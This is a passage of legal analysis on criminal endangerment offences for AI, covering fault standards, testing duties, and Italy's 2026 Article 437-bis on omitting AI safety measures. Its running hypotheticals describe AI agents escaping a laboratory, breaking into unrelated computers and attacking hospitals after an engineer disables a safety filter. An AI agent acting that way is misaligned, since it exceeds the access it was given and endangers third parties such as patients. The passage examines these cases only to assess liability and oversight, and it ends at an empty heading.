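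Ten Voorde looks for principles that would stop legislatures from criminalising too much. His main example is Article 421 of the Dutch Penal Code, which since October 2013 has punished the financing of terrorism with up to eight years in prison, whether or not an attack follows. He begins with a standard analysis that weighs the seriousness of the harm against the social value of the conduct and the side effects of a ban. This works for concrete endangerment, but as the harm becomes more remote, the side effects grow, and the analysis treats liberty as only one factor among others. A further principle, that the harm must be serious and the offence no wider than its purpose requires, does not distinguish concrete from abstract offences.

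Ten Voorde shows that requiring criminal intent can extend criminal liability rather than limit it. Dutch police searched the flat of Samir A. and found fertiliser, batteries, Christmas tree lights and maps of government buildings. His telephone calls showed that he wanted to attack the parliament, among other places. An appeal court acquitted him because his preparations were too primitive to threaten anyone. In 2007 the Supreme Court took the view that objects harmless in themselves could still count as preparation, given what he meant to do with them. A court that took the same approach to AI might convict a would-be hacker whose model could not hack anything.

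Ten Voorde finds duties attached to a role more useful. A statute can name the people it addresses, such as employees in a certain position, and refer to written standards for their work. He warns, however, that such an offence may widen as the standards multiply. An AI offence that named developers and operators and listed their duties would be narrower than a ban on "dangerous use of AI". If it instead adopted whatever the industry's standards required, new standards would widen it without a vote in parliament.

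He also warns that the more vaguely a legislature describes an offence, the sooner the police can treat somebody as a suspect, search them and arrest them, even if the case never reaches a court. Under a badly drafted AI law, a university laboratory could lose its computers for months without anyone there being convicted.

### Possession and failure to safeguard

Andrew Ashworth, a British criminal lawyer, criticises possession offences on similar grounds in *The Unfairness of Risk-Based Possession Offences*. He argues that they depart from basic doctrines of criminal law, exceed the proper limits of endangerment offences, and cause particular problems in sentencing. A ban on possessing a dangerous AI model would raise the same sentencing problems. If a company kept the model in a vault, the judge would have to set a penalty for a disaster that the company had done nothing to bring about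 and that might never happen.

Ashworth's exception for people who fail to safeguard a dangerous object matters most for AI, because it would allow an offence of storing model weights insecurely. There are good reasons to accept it. The owner can comply without giving up the model, and he is blamed for his own carelessness, not for the thief's crime. The exception also answers much of von Hirsch's worry, because the sentence can depend on how poor the security was and how dangerous the model is. A court can investigate both without guessing what a thief might have done.

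Weights are not an object in the ordinary sense, but the same reasoning applies to them, though only while the owner controls access to them. If a developer has published a model's weights, a user who leaves her own copy on an unlocked laptop has exposed nothing, since a thief could download the same file. An offence of failing to safeguard weights should therefore apply only to weights that are not already public.

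### Who judges the risk better?

An abstract offence makes the researcher defer to the legislature's estimate of the danger, even though she has tested her firewall and no legislator has seen it. This makes it hard to prove that the legislature is the better judge, as Fissell demands. One of his examples is a simpler case, a New York law that requires ice cutters to fence off their cuttings until the ice is three inches thick, which anyone can measure. It is much harder for a legislature to measure how likely an agent is to escape from a particular laboratory.

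The developer usually knows its own model better, but the state may know more about what happens outside the laboratory, such as which hospitals have weak defences, what went wrong at competing companies, and which foreign intelligence services are trying to steal weights. Each needs the other's information to judge well how dangerous it would be to release an agent.

Even a developer with perfect information would not be entitled to decide alone whether to put other people at risk. Suppose it calculates correctly that a run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disabling a hospital. It still has to decide whether that chance is acceptable, and the patients would bear most of the risk while the company collected most of the profit. Husak similarly argues that whether 60 miles per hour is unreasonable on the New Jersey Turnpike depends on how one balances drivers' interests against those of their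 possible victims. Fissell's objection concerns who can estimate a risk more accurately, so it has less force against the claim that a public body should decide how much risk strangers must accept.

The state could largely meet Fissell's demand by requiring developers to give an expert agency their test results, including the bad ones, before the agency lists a model. A parliament that wrote the list itself after a frightening news story would not meet the demand. The agency should also explain each listing in public, so that a developer with better evidence can challenge it.

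### Constitutional limits

Germany's constitution leaves the legislature a good deal of freedom. In its cannabis decision of March 1994, the Federal Constitutional Court asked whether criminal penalties were suitable, necessary and proportionate, and upheld them even for possessing small amounts. It accepted that when experts dispute a danger, legislators may act on a reasonable view of it. But it expected prosecutors to drop cases involving small amounts for occasional personal use that put nobody else at risk. The law could still cover more people than necessary because prosecutors would spare those who least deserved punishment.

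Many German scholars wanted a stricter limit, under which the state could create a crime only if it protected a legitimate interest. In 2008 the same court upheld the ban on sexual intercourse between siblings and rejected the idea that the theory of protected interests binds the legislature beyond what the constitution requires. Duff and Marshall would not expect the theory to settle much anyway. They note that a legislature committed to protecting certain interests could still find reasons to punish conduct that threatens none of them, if doing so prevented other people's violations.

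Italy's Constitutional Court is more demanding. Under its principle of *offensività*, an offence must involve harm or danger to a protected interest. In judgment 360 of 1995, on growing cannabis, the court applied this principle to both the legislature and trial judges. The legislature may not criminalise a type of conduct that threatens no protected interest, and the trial judge must acquit a defendant whose conduct could not have threatened the interest at all. Abstract endangerment offences can survive this test. In judgment 333 of 1991, the court had allowed the legislature to presume danger if the presumption was not arbitrary and matched what usually happens.

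Under the 1995 judgment, the researcher would have a good defence in Italy if her firewall made an intrusion impossible, and a weaker one if it only made an intrusion unlikely. In Germany she would depend more on a sympathetic prosecutor, which is less reassuring for someone deciding whether to start an experiment.

### Licences, a safety defence and administrative penalties

A licence could exempt skilled drivers in advance. Duff and Marshall imagine drivers who pass an advanced test being allowed to exceed the ordinary limits, while remaining liable if they drive dangerously. This is better than adding "unless you can safely exceed them" to the speed limits, because overconfident drivers would think the exception applied to them. Husak reports that Feinberg also preferred licences for pollution, where each factory's contribution may be harmless on its own.

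Duff and Marshall see several difficulties. Somebody has to pay for the tests, and if applicants pay, the rich can buy their way out of rules that bind everyone else. A driver who would have passed but never applied is still guilty. In AI, the first problem could be serious, because large companies can afford lawyers and testing teams while a university group may not be able to. The agency could reduce it by charging according to income and approving standard laboratory set-ups in advance. The second problem is less troubling, because it is reasonable to expect researchers to apply for a licence if it is cheap and quick to get.

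The second remedy is to let her prove at trial that the run was safe. Husak's causal condition supports this, as does section 2.12 of the Model Penal Code, which directs courts to dismiss a case if the conduct did not cause or threaten the harm that the offence exists to prevent. Duff and Marshall would accept this defence to a charge of endangerment, but they think the charge here is breaking a regulation, and evidence of safety is no defence to that. They do think the prosecution should normally have to prove that the defendant was in some way at fault for the breach, so a driver who could not have known her speed would have a defence.

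Their reply is consistent, but it holds only if the statute describes the offence accurately. If an AI law labels the offender dangerous and carries a sentence of years in prison, the defendant should be able to show that she was not dangerous. If it punishes a breach of the safeguard rule with a modest penalty, the defence is less necessary. A legislature that allows this defence should accept as evidence only tests that the company completed and recorded before the run. Otherwise companies whose agents happened to do no harm would hire experts afterwards to explain why harm had been impossible. A record made beforehand shows that the company knew the run was safe, and the researcher has such a record.

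In the summary of his article, ten Voorde mentions a related defence of voluntary abandonment, which he thinks may help to spare people whose acts were relatively innocent. It would suit a company that stopped a run in good time, but it would not help the researcher, who had no reason to stop.

The third remedy treats the breach as a regulatory offence rather than a crime. German law calls this an *Ordnungswidrigkeit*, and driving with a blood alcohol level of 0.5 per mille is an example. Duff and Marshall consider this the natural objection to their second route: if a rule exists only to prevent harm and the conduct was not wrong before the rule existed, a penalty without a criminal conviction seems enough. They answer that a person who breaks a justified rule still commits a public wrong, and that criminal courts exist to mark public wrongs. They also point out that calling an offence regulatory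 does not settle every question about it. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state cannot avoid the guarantees of a fair criminal trial merely by using that label.

Ten Voorde wants the legislature to explain why it needs criminal law if the rule can already be enforced another way, and to avoid punishing the same conduct more than once. The legislature would struggle to justify using criminal law for a first breach of the agent rule when nobody proves danger. An administrative fine would deter most small developers, and the agency could also order the agent offline. Very large companies might treat the fine as a cost of doing business, so it should rise with their revenue and with each repeated breach. A company that defied an order to switch off its agent could not offer the researcher's excuse, because the agency would already have told it exactly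 what to do.

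## Fault: what a developer or operator must have known or neglected

A company that defies an order to switch off its agent cannot plausibly claim that it knew of no danger. But most companies will never receive such an order, and after an accident they will say that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. This can be a good defence under the ordinary law of negligence, which is one of the main reasons lawyers began to consider endangerment offences for AI.

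If a patient died at stage 5 of the running example, a German prosecutor would probably charge negligent homicide under section 222 of the Criminal Code. She would have to show that a particular person failed to take due care, that this failure caused the death, and that the person could have foreseen and avoided it. She could not charge the agent instead. In *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, Sachoulidou (2024) considers it premature to treat AI systems as persons because they lack the self-awareness and free judgement that criminal blame requires.

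### Foreseeing what an agent will do

A driver who knows his brakes are faulty has a good idea of what could happen. The owner of a self-driving car has much less reason to expect that it will hit somebody because it briefly misread a reflection from a roof. Systems that keep learning after release are even harder to predict. In 2004 Andreas Matthias gave the example of a robot pet that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child. Its makers let it learn, but they may never have considered that it could learn to gallop.

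The result of a trial can depend on how precisely the defendant must have foreseen the harm. Every engineer knows that machines sometimes fail, so if that knowledge were enough, an engineer would be guilty after almost any accident. But she would almost never be guilty if she had to foresee that a particular patient's ventilator would fail. A sensible middle position is to ask whether she could have foreseen the kind of event that occurred, such as an agent breaking into computers unrelated to its task.

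Developers could more easily claim to be surprised by an intrusion of this sort when most of the legal literature on AI appeared. The test incidents reported in July 2026 have made it hard to call one unimaginable. Surprise is still a good defence when the system's behaviour is new. Sachoulidou would accept it then, because she thinks negligence should not cover harm that a system's own learning made unpredictable, unless the law required the person to supervise that learning and to stop the system if it became dangerous.

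An abstract endangerment offence avoids most of the argument about foreseeability. The prosecution has to prove that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the system was on the list and that a required safeguard was off, but not that she could foresee what the agent would do next. Section 316 works the same way for drunk drivers. A suitability offence brings back part of the foreseeability problem, because the defendant must at least have been able to see what the system was capable of.

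### Causation and the many contributors

To prove causation, the prosecution must first show that this kind of product can cause this kind of harm. Ibold (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Strafrecht*, thinks this is normally easy to show for AI products, unlike medicines. The prosecution must also show that proper care would have prevented the harm. If a company skipped a security check before launch, but the check might well have missed the weakness that the agent exploited, a German court should acquit. Some German scholars would convict anyway if the omission made the harm more likely, but Ibold rejects this.

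Sachoulidou thinks the law should sometimes accept that no human is criminally responsible. If a system was so unpredictable that nobody can trace the harm to a particular mistake, a court that convicted the nearest human would use that person as a means to reduce impunity.

An abstract offence removes both problems because the prosecution has no harm to trace. The acquittal of the drunk driver in Bavaria showed that a concrete offence does not remove them.

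The next difficulty is the "problem of many hands", as Dennis Thompson called it in 1980 when writing about public officials. A self-driving car might crash because somebody labelled the training data badly, a programmer overlooked an error, a tester rushed the final check and the directors wanted an early launch. Perhaps none of them could have foreseen that their own mistake would kill someone six months later.

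An abstract offence reduces this problem because the court can focus on the single decision to run the agent with a safeguard off, rather than on several years of development. But to convict an individual, the prosecution still has to show whose job it was to check the safeguard.

Ibold would therefore fine the company itself. German law normally allows such a fine only if somebody in a leading position committed the breach, whereas under European competition law a breach by anyone within the company is enough. She would extend the European model to AI, and would not let a company escape a fine by showing that its employees had ignored internal rules. This seems fair, because the company divided up the work and can find out who did what much more easily than a prosecutor can.

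### Permitted risk

Permitted risk is danger that the law tolerates because the activity is useful and those involved take due care. Cars kill people even when everyone obeys the rules, yet selling cars is not a crime. The doctrine limits how much care the law can demand. A developer who has taken every precaution the law requires is not negligent, even if the remaining risk leads to a death.

According to Sachoulidou, the main advantage of this approach is that society can keep the benefits of a new technology, which a general ban on creating danger would destroy. Companies that follow recognised standards also have a basis for arguing that they acted lawfully.

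She sees several drawbacks. Some victims will suffer harm without redress. Lawmakers have to decide how much risk to allow while people are still getting used to AI and the technology is changing faster than the law. Industry also helps write the technical standards, and it may be more interested in keeping costs down than in protecting people.

The permission should therefore not be permanent. Sachoulidou would reconsider it once people no longer had good reason to trust the precautions. Universität Würzburg's *Infobrief Strafrechtliche Produkthaftung* similarly describes how, where product law tolerates some design faults, the makers who profit from the product must in return monitor it after sale and act when they learn of new dangers. An AI developer that learned of a way around its safeguards could then no longer rely on having met the standard at launch.

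An endangerment offence must allow for permitted risk. Ibold points out that German criminal law must not punish what another rule of equal or higher rank allows. If a regulator had lawfully approved an agent with certain safeguards, a court could not convict the company under a vague offence of releasing AI "without sufficient safeguards" for running the agent as approved. The abstract rule for AI agents avoids this conflict because it lists the systems and prescribes the safeguards. A suitability rule would need an express exception for companies that reasonably relied on an approval.

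### Sachoulidou's alternative

Sachoulidou compares permitted risk with a second approach, creating new endangerment offences. Her example is an offence of creating or maintaining a source of danger by releasing an AI system with unlimited learning possibilities and too few safeguards.

The advantage is that courts would no longer have to establish causation. But she doubts that the offence would encourage innovation, since it might discourage developers from building systems that improve with use. She also worries that legislatures would criminalise too much, when criminal law is supposed to play only a supporting role.

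It is also unclear who should pass the law. Most EU member states do not produce AI systems, so they probably lack the expertise to draft a good offence. The EU can require its members to criminalise something only under limited conditions, for example where an existing EU policy needs criminal penalties to be effective. In 2024 she thought it was too early to say that this condition was met for most AI.

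She calls both approaches imperfect but favours regulation, with criminal law following once lawmakers understand the industry. This is compatible with her view that some harm should go unpunished, because a developer may be innocent of a death he could not foresee and still be guilty of releasing the system without safeguards.

The two approaches also depend on each other, because an offence of creating unacceptable danger must define how much danger is acceptable. Her example of an offence has a different weakness because it refers to learning. Today's large models mostly stop learning when training ends, and they surprise people because they encounter new tasks and have powerful tools. The hacking agent at stage 3 might therefore fall outside her offence, although such an offence should cover systems like it.

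### Should Germany have a general offence for AI products?

The most radical proposal Ibold considers is strict criminal liability, under which a company or its staff would be guilty whenever their product caused harm, even if no one was at fault. She thinks it might well be effective, because companies would investigate risks more thoroughly than negligence law demands and would do dangerous things less often.

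She nevertheless rejects strict liability. It would allow a company to release a product but punish the company if somebody got hurt, whereas a crime has to be a breach of a prohibition. It also violates the guilt principle, which in Germany allows punishment only for intent or negligence. Because this principle is partly based on human dignity, no gain in safety can outweigh it.

Endangerment offences avoid both objections, since they forbid something and require fault. The criminal lawyer Hilgendorf has suggested an offence of putting dangerous products on the market without sufficient safeguards. Lohmann, another German scholar, considered one limited to AI systems that continue to learn in use. Both would allow the offence to require that the product then caused harm, but the prosecution would not have to show that proper care would have prevented it. German law already has such a condition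 for brawls. Under section 231, a participant is guilty only if somebody dies or is seriously injured, whether or not he could have foreseen it.

Ibold thinks this condition would itself conflict with the guilt principle. It would also remove the main benefit of an endangerment offence for AI, because the state would again have to wait for a victim.

Freund has gone further and proposed an offence for all products, modelled on medicines law. It would cover anyone responsible for marketing a product that could injure or kill people, or is strongly suspected of being able to. The maximum sentence would be five years in prison, or three for negligence.

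Lohmann ended up opposing the offence she had examined, because she thought civil law and the existing crimes could protect people well enough and criminal law should be a last resort. Ibold also concludes that Germany is legally allowed to create a general endangerment offence for AI but should not. In her view, AI products are not inherently more dangerous than other technical products, and an offence covering all of them would not fit the EU's approach of regulating AI according to risk. She would punish most breaches of AI rules with fines and reserve any criminal penalties for AI applications that the law prohibits outright.

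Münster's *Bestrafte Innovation?* (2022) examines how the existing offences of negligent killing and injury apply to people who market self-learning machines. It also looks at American law, and concludes that criminal law should not withdraw from this field. Ibold notes that Münster shares much of her concern that if the state left everything to civil claims, enforcement would depend on whether victims decided to sue. She would also keep the existing offences, and objects only to adding a general one.

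Her objection is convincing for AI products as a whole, because it would be absurd to threaten the maker of a spam filter with prison. It is much weaker against a rule limited to a short list of systems that have shown dangerous abilities in tests. Such a rule is itself based on risk. It also flatly prohibits running a listed system without its safeguards, so it is close to the cases in which she would tolerate criminal penalties.

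### Can anyone stop the agent in time?

Negligence also requires that the defendant was able to prevent the harm. Some governments have tried to ensure that someone can, by designating a person who must take over when the machine cannot handle a situation. Since 2021, drivers in France have not been criminally liable for traffic offences that occur while an automated system is properly in control of the car. They must remain ready to take over when the system signals, and become liable again if they ignore the signal.

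In 2022 the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland proposed a similar immunity for the "user-in-charge" of a self-driving car. This person could stop watching the road but would have to respond to a clear alert. The commissions did not say how many seconds the user should get to respond, although that figure largely determines whether the scheme is fair. People who supervise reliable machines soon stop paying attention, even if they know the machines sometimes fail. Several alarms at once can disorient airline pilots who suddenly have to take over.

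In 2018 a committee reviewing Singapore's Penal Code proposed two offences covering all computer programs, each with a maximum of one year in prison. One would punish people who endanger others by rashly or negligently making, altering or using a program, whether or not harm follows. The other would punish people who have a program in their care that is likely to cause injury, danger or annoyance to the public and who knowingly fail to take reasonable steps to prevent this. "Annoyance" is far too broad, since it could cover a rude chatbot. A committee of the Singapore Academy of Law objected in 2021 that neither offence made clear what a person had to do. One alternative it considered was to copy workplace safety law, which requires employers to take all reasonably practicable measures.

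At stage 3 the company might put a technician in charge of 200 agents, each able to send a harmful command within a second. Convicting her for missing one such command would be unfair. Supervisors of dangerous agents should have to be trained and licensed, so that they cannot plead ignorance of how the system works. The company should also have to measure how long trained people take to notice a problem and stop the agent. If they cannot stop it in time, whoever approved the arrangement is at fault.

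### Four standards of fault at stage 3

Suppose an engineer switches off the filter that blocks attacks on outside systems, because it keeps interrupting the agent. According to a test report, the agent attacks such systems in a quarter of runs without the filter. An executive approves the launch. The customer, a delivery firm, asks the agent to tidy up its databases, and no harm has yet occurred.

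The engineer deliberately switched off the filter, but that does not mean she intended any danger. The table shows what evidence would prove each kind of fault about the danger. Under strict liability, the prosecution does not have to prove any such fault.

| Defendant | Intent | Recklessness | Gross negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Messages showing that she wanted an attack | She had read the report | She never asked what the filter was for | A log showing that she switched it off |
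| Executive | Messages showing that he wanted an attack | He had read the report and approved the launch | He approved the launch without asking for test results | His approval of the launch |
| Company | Proof that its leaders wanted an attack | Proof that its leaders knew the results | It had no procedure for checking safeguards before launch | Proof that its agent ran without the filter |
| Customer | Instructions to attack somebody | It knew the filter was off and what could follow | It ignored an obvious warning | Proof that the agent was doing its task |

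A rule that covered only intentional conduct would help as little here as the law of attempt. Sachoulidou doubts whether having a general idea that an AI system might do some damage is enough for intent, even under the broader German concept of intent, which includes accepting a likely result.

A recklessness standard works well against an executive who has read a report of the risk, but one who has told his staff not to send him bad news may escape liability. The standard also varies by country. Under the Model Penal Code, someone who is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignores it is reckless, even if he expects nothing to go wrong. German law has no separate category of recklessness. It treats an executive who knows the risk as negligent if he seriously trusts that nothing will go wrong, and as acting with intent if he accepts the danger.

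Strict liability is the easiest standard to enforce and the least fair. It would make the delivery firm liable even though the firm had no way of knowing that the filter was off. According to Ibold's analysis, German law would not allow strict liability for any crime.

Gross negligence, a standard also relevant to Italy's Article 437-bis, is the best minimum standard of fault for individuals who could go to prison. It covers an executive who did not ask for the test results, but not an engineer who made a small mistake that any competent colleague might have made. Ordinary negligence should be enough to fine the company, which can divide the checking among many people and cannot be imprisoned. Proof that somebody knew the test results should increase the penalty.

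### Does the law reward companies for not testing?

If the executive orders a test and the result is bad, the report he receives is the best evidence against him. If he orders no test, the prosecution may be able to prove only negligence, so he might not be guilty at all under a rule that requires recklessness. Rebecca Williams warned the House of Lords in 2017 that people who use machine learning have a strong incentive not to find out what their system is doing, since ignorance helps them deny liability.

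Existing doctrines help only a little with the incentive to avoid learning whether an agent is dangerous. Under section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, a person counts as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it doesn't. This covers an executive who strongly suspects that the agent is dangerous and cancels the test to avoid confirmation, but not one who has never thought about the matter. Strict liability would remove the incentive to stay ignorant, but it would do so by punishing people who had done nothing wrong.

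A better answer is a legal duty on the developer or operator to complete prescribed tests before running a powerful system online, and to keep the results. Running the system untested would be an offence in itself, and the missing record would be evidence of it. A bad result would not be a crime, but the company would have to add safeguards and test again. If it did, the report would help its defence.

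The expected penalty for skipping the test has to exceed the expected cost of taking it. Suppose a test costs €1 million and has a 30% chance of revealing a fault that costs €10 million to repair. The expected cost of testing and repairing any fault is €1 million + 0.3 × €10 million = €4 million. If inspectors catch one in five companies that skip the test, the fine has to exceed €20 million to make testing cheaper, leaving aside what an accident might cost the company. If inspectors check the record of every listed system before its first run, a fine of a little over €4 million is enough. The maximum penalty for skipping the test should also be no lower than the one for running a system after a bad result. Otherwise a company that expects a bad result would still prefer to skip the test.

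Companies could respond by testing badly, for example by giving the agent too little time or hiring testers who rarely find anything. This is a further reason to let the agency choose the tests and have independent testers run or check them.

Research that goes beyond the official tests is a harder problem. A duty to test covers only what the agency already knows to look for, and a company's own scientists are often the first to discover a new danger. If their discoveries exposed the company to prosecution, its lawyers might tell them to stop looking. One solution is to protect a company that pauses the system and reports the discovery promptly. Prosecutors could not then use the report as evidence of fault in earlier runs, but they could still use it if the company carried on as before.

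The British law commissions' proposals for self-driving cars would make it a crime to withhold safety information from the regulator or to misrepresent it. Senior managers who consented to this or connived at it would also be liable, and the offence would be more serious if it led to death or serious injury. Under a similar rule for AI, executives would risk much more by hiding a bad report than by receiving one.

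Even good tests will sometimes miss a danger. If a company has passed the prescribed tests honestly and its agent then attacks a hospital in a way nobody had seen before, that first attack should count as permitted risk. If the company then restarts the agent without changing anything, it can no longer claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

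## Italy's 2026 offence of omitting AI safety measures

Under Article 437-bis of Italy's Criminal Code, in force since 30 September 2026, a developer who omits safety measures from certain AI systems can go to prison if the omission puts people in danger, even if nobody is hurt. The offence requires at least gross negligence. Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September introduced it, as NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reported when the decree appeared in the official gazette.

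The article applies only to systems that the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, classes as high-risk. Open's *In vigore il primo articolo del Codice penale sull’intelligenza artificiale* (2026) describes these, with some simplification, as systems for sensitive tasks in which people's health, safety or fundamental rights may be at stake. To convict, a court must also find one of a few kinds of conduct and a resulting danger.

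### Omissions, tampering and the professional user

According to Mondaq (2026), the first paragraph of the final text covers anyone who fails to adopt the technical safety measures prescribed for designing, training, producing or marketing a high-risk system. The measures must be of a kind that prevents malfunctions or tampering. The paragraph also covers failure to provide for human oversight, which Open explains as a person being able to monitor the system, recognise when something is going wrong, and correct or stop it.

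The second paragraph punishes anyone who tampers with a high-risk system, unless the act amounts to a more serious crime. It would apply, for example, to a hacker who reprograms a hospital's diagnostic system. The penalties are higher than for an omission because the government considers active interference worse.

The first two paragraphs require intent. The third extends only the first to gross negligence, so careless tampering is not an offence under this article. Gross negligence reduces the penalty by between a sixth and a third, so the ordinary range of one to five years becomes eight months to four years and two months. According to the government's explanatory report, in Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), the gross negligence standard comes from a 2017 law on medical liability. The government wanted to punish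 only glaring breaches because AI technology changes quickly and national, European and international standards overlap.

Under the last paragraph, professional users, such as a hospital or a city that uses a high-risk system in its work, are guilty only if they intentionally omit human oversight and danger results. In the June draft, professional use fell under the first paragraph, so a grossly negligent user could have gone to prison too. The government changed this on 4 August, according to Rinaldini (2026) in *Intelligenza artificiale*.

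The change protects a nurse who misses an alarm because she is watching too many screens. But it also protects a hospital director who never asked whether anyone was watching them, and his carelessness is much harder to excuse. Prosecutors could still charge him with negligent homicide if a patient died. If the patient narrowly survived, Article 437-bis would not apply to him, although a developer who was equally careless about oversight could be guilty.

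### What the penalties depend on

The penalty depends on what the offender put in danger. The table gives the prison terms in years for the intentional offences. Rinaldini describes the draft, which had different penalty tiers, because the final text was not yet available.

| Interest in danger | Omission, draft | Omission, final text | Tampering, draft | Tampering, final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
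| Life or safety of individuals | 1–5 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 2–6 |
| Public safety | 2–8 | 1–5 | 3–10 | 2–6 |
| Security of the State | 2–8 | 2–8 | 3–10 | 3–10 |

Under the final text, a developer who endangers a whole town faces the same sentencing range as one who endangers a single patient. A judge can pass a longer sentence within that range for the greater danger, but strangely, only a danger to the State raises the maximum. Merging the two kinds of danger does help prosecutors, who no longer need to prove whether the danger threatened the public or only one person.

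The company can also be liable under the new Article 25-vicies of Legislative Decree 231 of 2001, which governs corporate liability for crimes. The fine is 600 to 1,000 "quotas". A judge normally sets the value of a quota between about €258 and €1,549 according to the company's finances, so the fine can range from about €155,000 to €1.55 million. In the example of the company that skipped its safety test, testing and repairs would have cost €4 million on average, so the company would have saved money by breaking the law even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine.

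Companies may worry more about the other sanctions. A court can suspend or revoke a company's licences, exclude it from subsidies, and ban it from advertising or from contracts with public bodies. The government left out a complete ban on doing business because it considered one disproportionate. But a company that sells traffic-light systems has few customers other than public bodies, so a ban on public contracts could put it out of business anyway.

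Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* explains that the company is liable only if one of its managers or staff committed the crime in its interest or to its advantage. Saving money on safety checks or getting a product to market sooner would count. Rinaldini notes that a company can be liable even if nobody identifies the individual offender, which helps prosecutors when many people worked on a system. They must still show that somebody's conduct met the definition of the crime, including the required fault.

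### From "concrete danger" to "danger"

Parliament had authorised the offence a year earlier in Article 24 of Law 132/2025. According to Agenda Digitale's *Decreto AI* (2026), the law required the government to create intentional or negligent offences for failing to adopt or update safety measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI systems. These offences were to apply when the failure caused a "concrete danger" to life, to public or individual safety, or to the security of the State. The draft's explanatory report repeats that punishment depends on a concrete danger.

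The final text omits the adjective "concrete". The wording quoted in Libero.it's *Arriva il reato di intelligenza artificiale insicura* (2026) requires only that the omission result in *pericolo* (danger). The government may have thought the adjective unnecessary, or may have wanted to make the offence easier to prove.

Commentators have not treated the change as a new kind of offence. Studio Cataldi still classifies the final text as a crime of concrete danger, as Rinaldini had classified the draft. According to Studio Cataldi, a software fault or a gap in the paperwork is not enough, and the court needs rigorous proof that the omission caused an actual danger. Cybersecurity360's *IA, responsabilità penali e civili* (2026) says only that the provision is built around danger and does not require harm.

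Studio Cataldi's reading is probably right. The offence requires danger to *result* from the omission, which would be pointless if the law presumed danger whenever a safeguard was missing. The preceding Article 437, on safety equipment at work, shows how the legislature writes an abstract offence. Its basic form punishes anyone who fails to install such equipment or removes it, and mentions no resulting danger.

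The constitution also gives judges a reason to read "danger" in Article 437-bis as "concrete danger". Under Article 76 of the constitution, the government may legislate on Parliament's behalf only within the principles that Parliament has laid down. If Article 437-bis covered omissions that endangered nobody, the government would have exceeded its authority, and the Constitutional Court could strike the article down to that extent.

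Even if the danger must be concrete, it is unclear how close the victim must have come to harm. German judges require a near-accident, but the Italian text does not require Italian courts to do so. No court can have settled this yet, because criminal law is not retroactive, so the offence covers only conduct since 30 September, and a case would take much longer than that to reach judgment.

### The traffic lights

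Open illustrates the offence with an example from the European Commission. An AI system that monitors traffic and sets the lights automatically is high-risk, because a malfunction can endanger road users. A system that analyses traffic data to improve the flow but does not control the traffic is not high-risk.

Suppose a company supplies a city with the first kind of system. To meet a deadline, its chief engineer deliberately leaves out a prescribed check that stops intersecting streets from getting a green light at the same time. One night both streets get a green light for forty seconds.

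If two cars brake hard and miss each other by a metre, the danger is clear, and the engineer could face one to five years in prison under Article 437-bis. If they collide and somebody dies, prosecutors could add a homicide charge, but Article 437-bis would have applied before the impact.

Suppose that cameras show no cars or pedestrians near the junction during those forty seconds. On a strict reading nobody was in danger, and the engineer is not guilty. A prosecutor might answer that the article also protects public safety, and that a public junction is dangerous to whoever might arrive. This argument has some appeal, since the junction was empty only by luck. But if the chance of someone arriving were enough, omitting the check would be a crime at almost any working junction, and Article 437-bis would become the abstract offence that Parliament did not authorise.

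A separate safety device might also detect the conflict and switch every light to flashing amber within half a second. The danger would then probably never become concrete, as in the German case where stability control kept the driver's car on course. If the company found the fault in its workshop before installing the system, there would be no danger under any interpretation.

The prosecution must also show that the omission caused the danger. If a broken cable caused the double green and the missing check could not have prevented it, the engineer has a good defence. If he overlooked the check rather than leaving it out on purpose, that would probably be gross negligence if the check's whole purpose was to prevent collisions, but probably not if it was an obscure setting that an experienced colleague might also have missed.

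In the same example, a hacker who changes the timing of the lights falls under the second paragraph. A city official who cancels the night shift to save money, knowing this will leave the system unwatched, may fall under the fourth. An operator who falls asleep on duty does not, because he did not intend to leave the lights unsupervised.

### Which safety measures are already prescribed?

The example assumed that a rule required the missing check. This may be the hardest element to prove, because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. These duties require developers to manage risks, make their systems robust and allow for human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, an EU regulation that La Porta (2026) dates to 8 July 2026, amended the AI Act and came into force on 27 July. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems with certain listed uses, including road traffic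 control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Italy's criminal penalties therefore began fourteen months before the first of the European duties they are supposed to reinforce.

Meta, which develops large AI models, raised this problem in its July 2026 submission to the Chamber of Deputies, *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell’AI Act*. It argued that without technical standards, judges would decide after the event which measures had been suitable. Developers would not know in advance what the law required, and two courts might reach opposite conclusions about the same technology. Meta also wanted a safe harbour, a rule protecting companies that comply with recognised requirements.

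The strength of this objection depends on how courts read the word *previste* ("prescribed" or "provided for"), which was already in the draft. If it means prescribed by a binding rule, prosecutors must first identify a rule the developer broke, much as French prosecutors must under Article 223-1. Developers would then have fair warning, but much of the offence would have no effect until December 2027. If the word also covers whatever good engineers usually do, the offence applies now, and Meta's complaint is justified.

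The narrower reading is better for a crime that carries a prison sentence. The article would still cover some cases in the meantime, because some machines and devices already have binding safety rules, which still apply when the manufacturer adds AI. If such a rule required a traffic-light controller to prevent conflicting green lights, the engineer could be guilty today.

Law 132 is less useful. *L 23.09.25, n.132* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025) sets out a general principle calling for specific security controls to make AI systems resilient against attempts to alter their use, behaviour, performance or security settings. The principle does not specify which controls, so an engineer could not tell from it whether a particular check was required.

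A prosecutor could argue that the rule on human oversight already applies in full. In the wording that Cybersecurity360 reports, "prescribed" describes the technical measures, while the article refers simply to "measures of human oversight". Applying the rule now might be fair if a developer had provided no way of stopping the system. It would be much less fair in a dispute over how many supervisors were needed, because the AI Act's own oversight duties are among those postponed.

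The offence also leaves a gap after a product goes on sale. Parliament asked the government to punish failures to adopt or *update* safety measures, but the reported text mentions only adopting them. Suppose a developer installs every required protection and learns a year later how attackers can get around one of them. To convict him for doing nothing, a court would have to treat the missing update as a new failure to adopt a measure. It might be reluctant to do so because Parliament named the two failures separately.

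### A general-purpose model running as an agent

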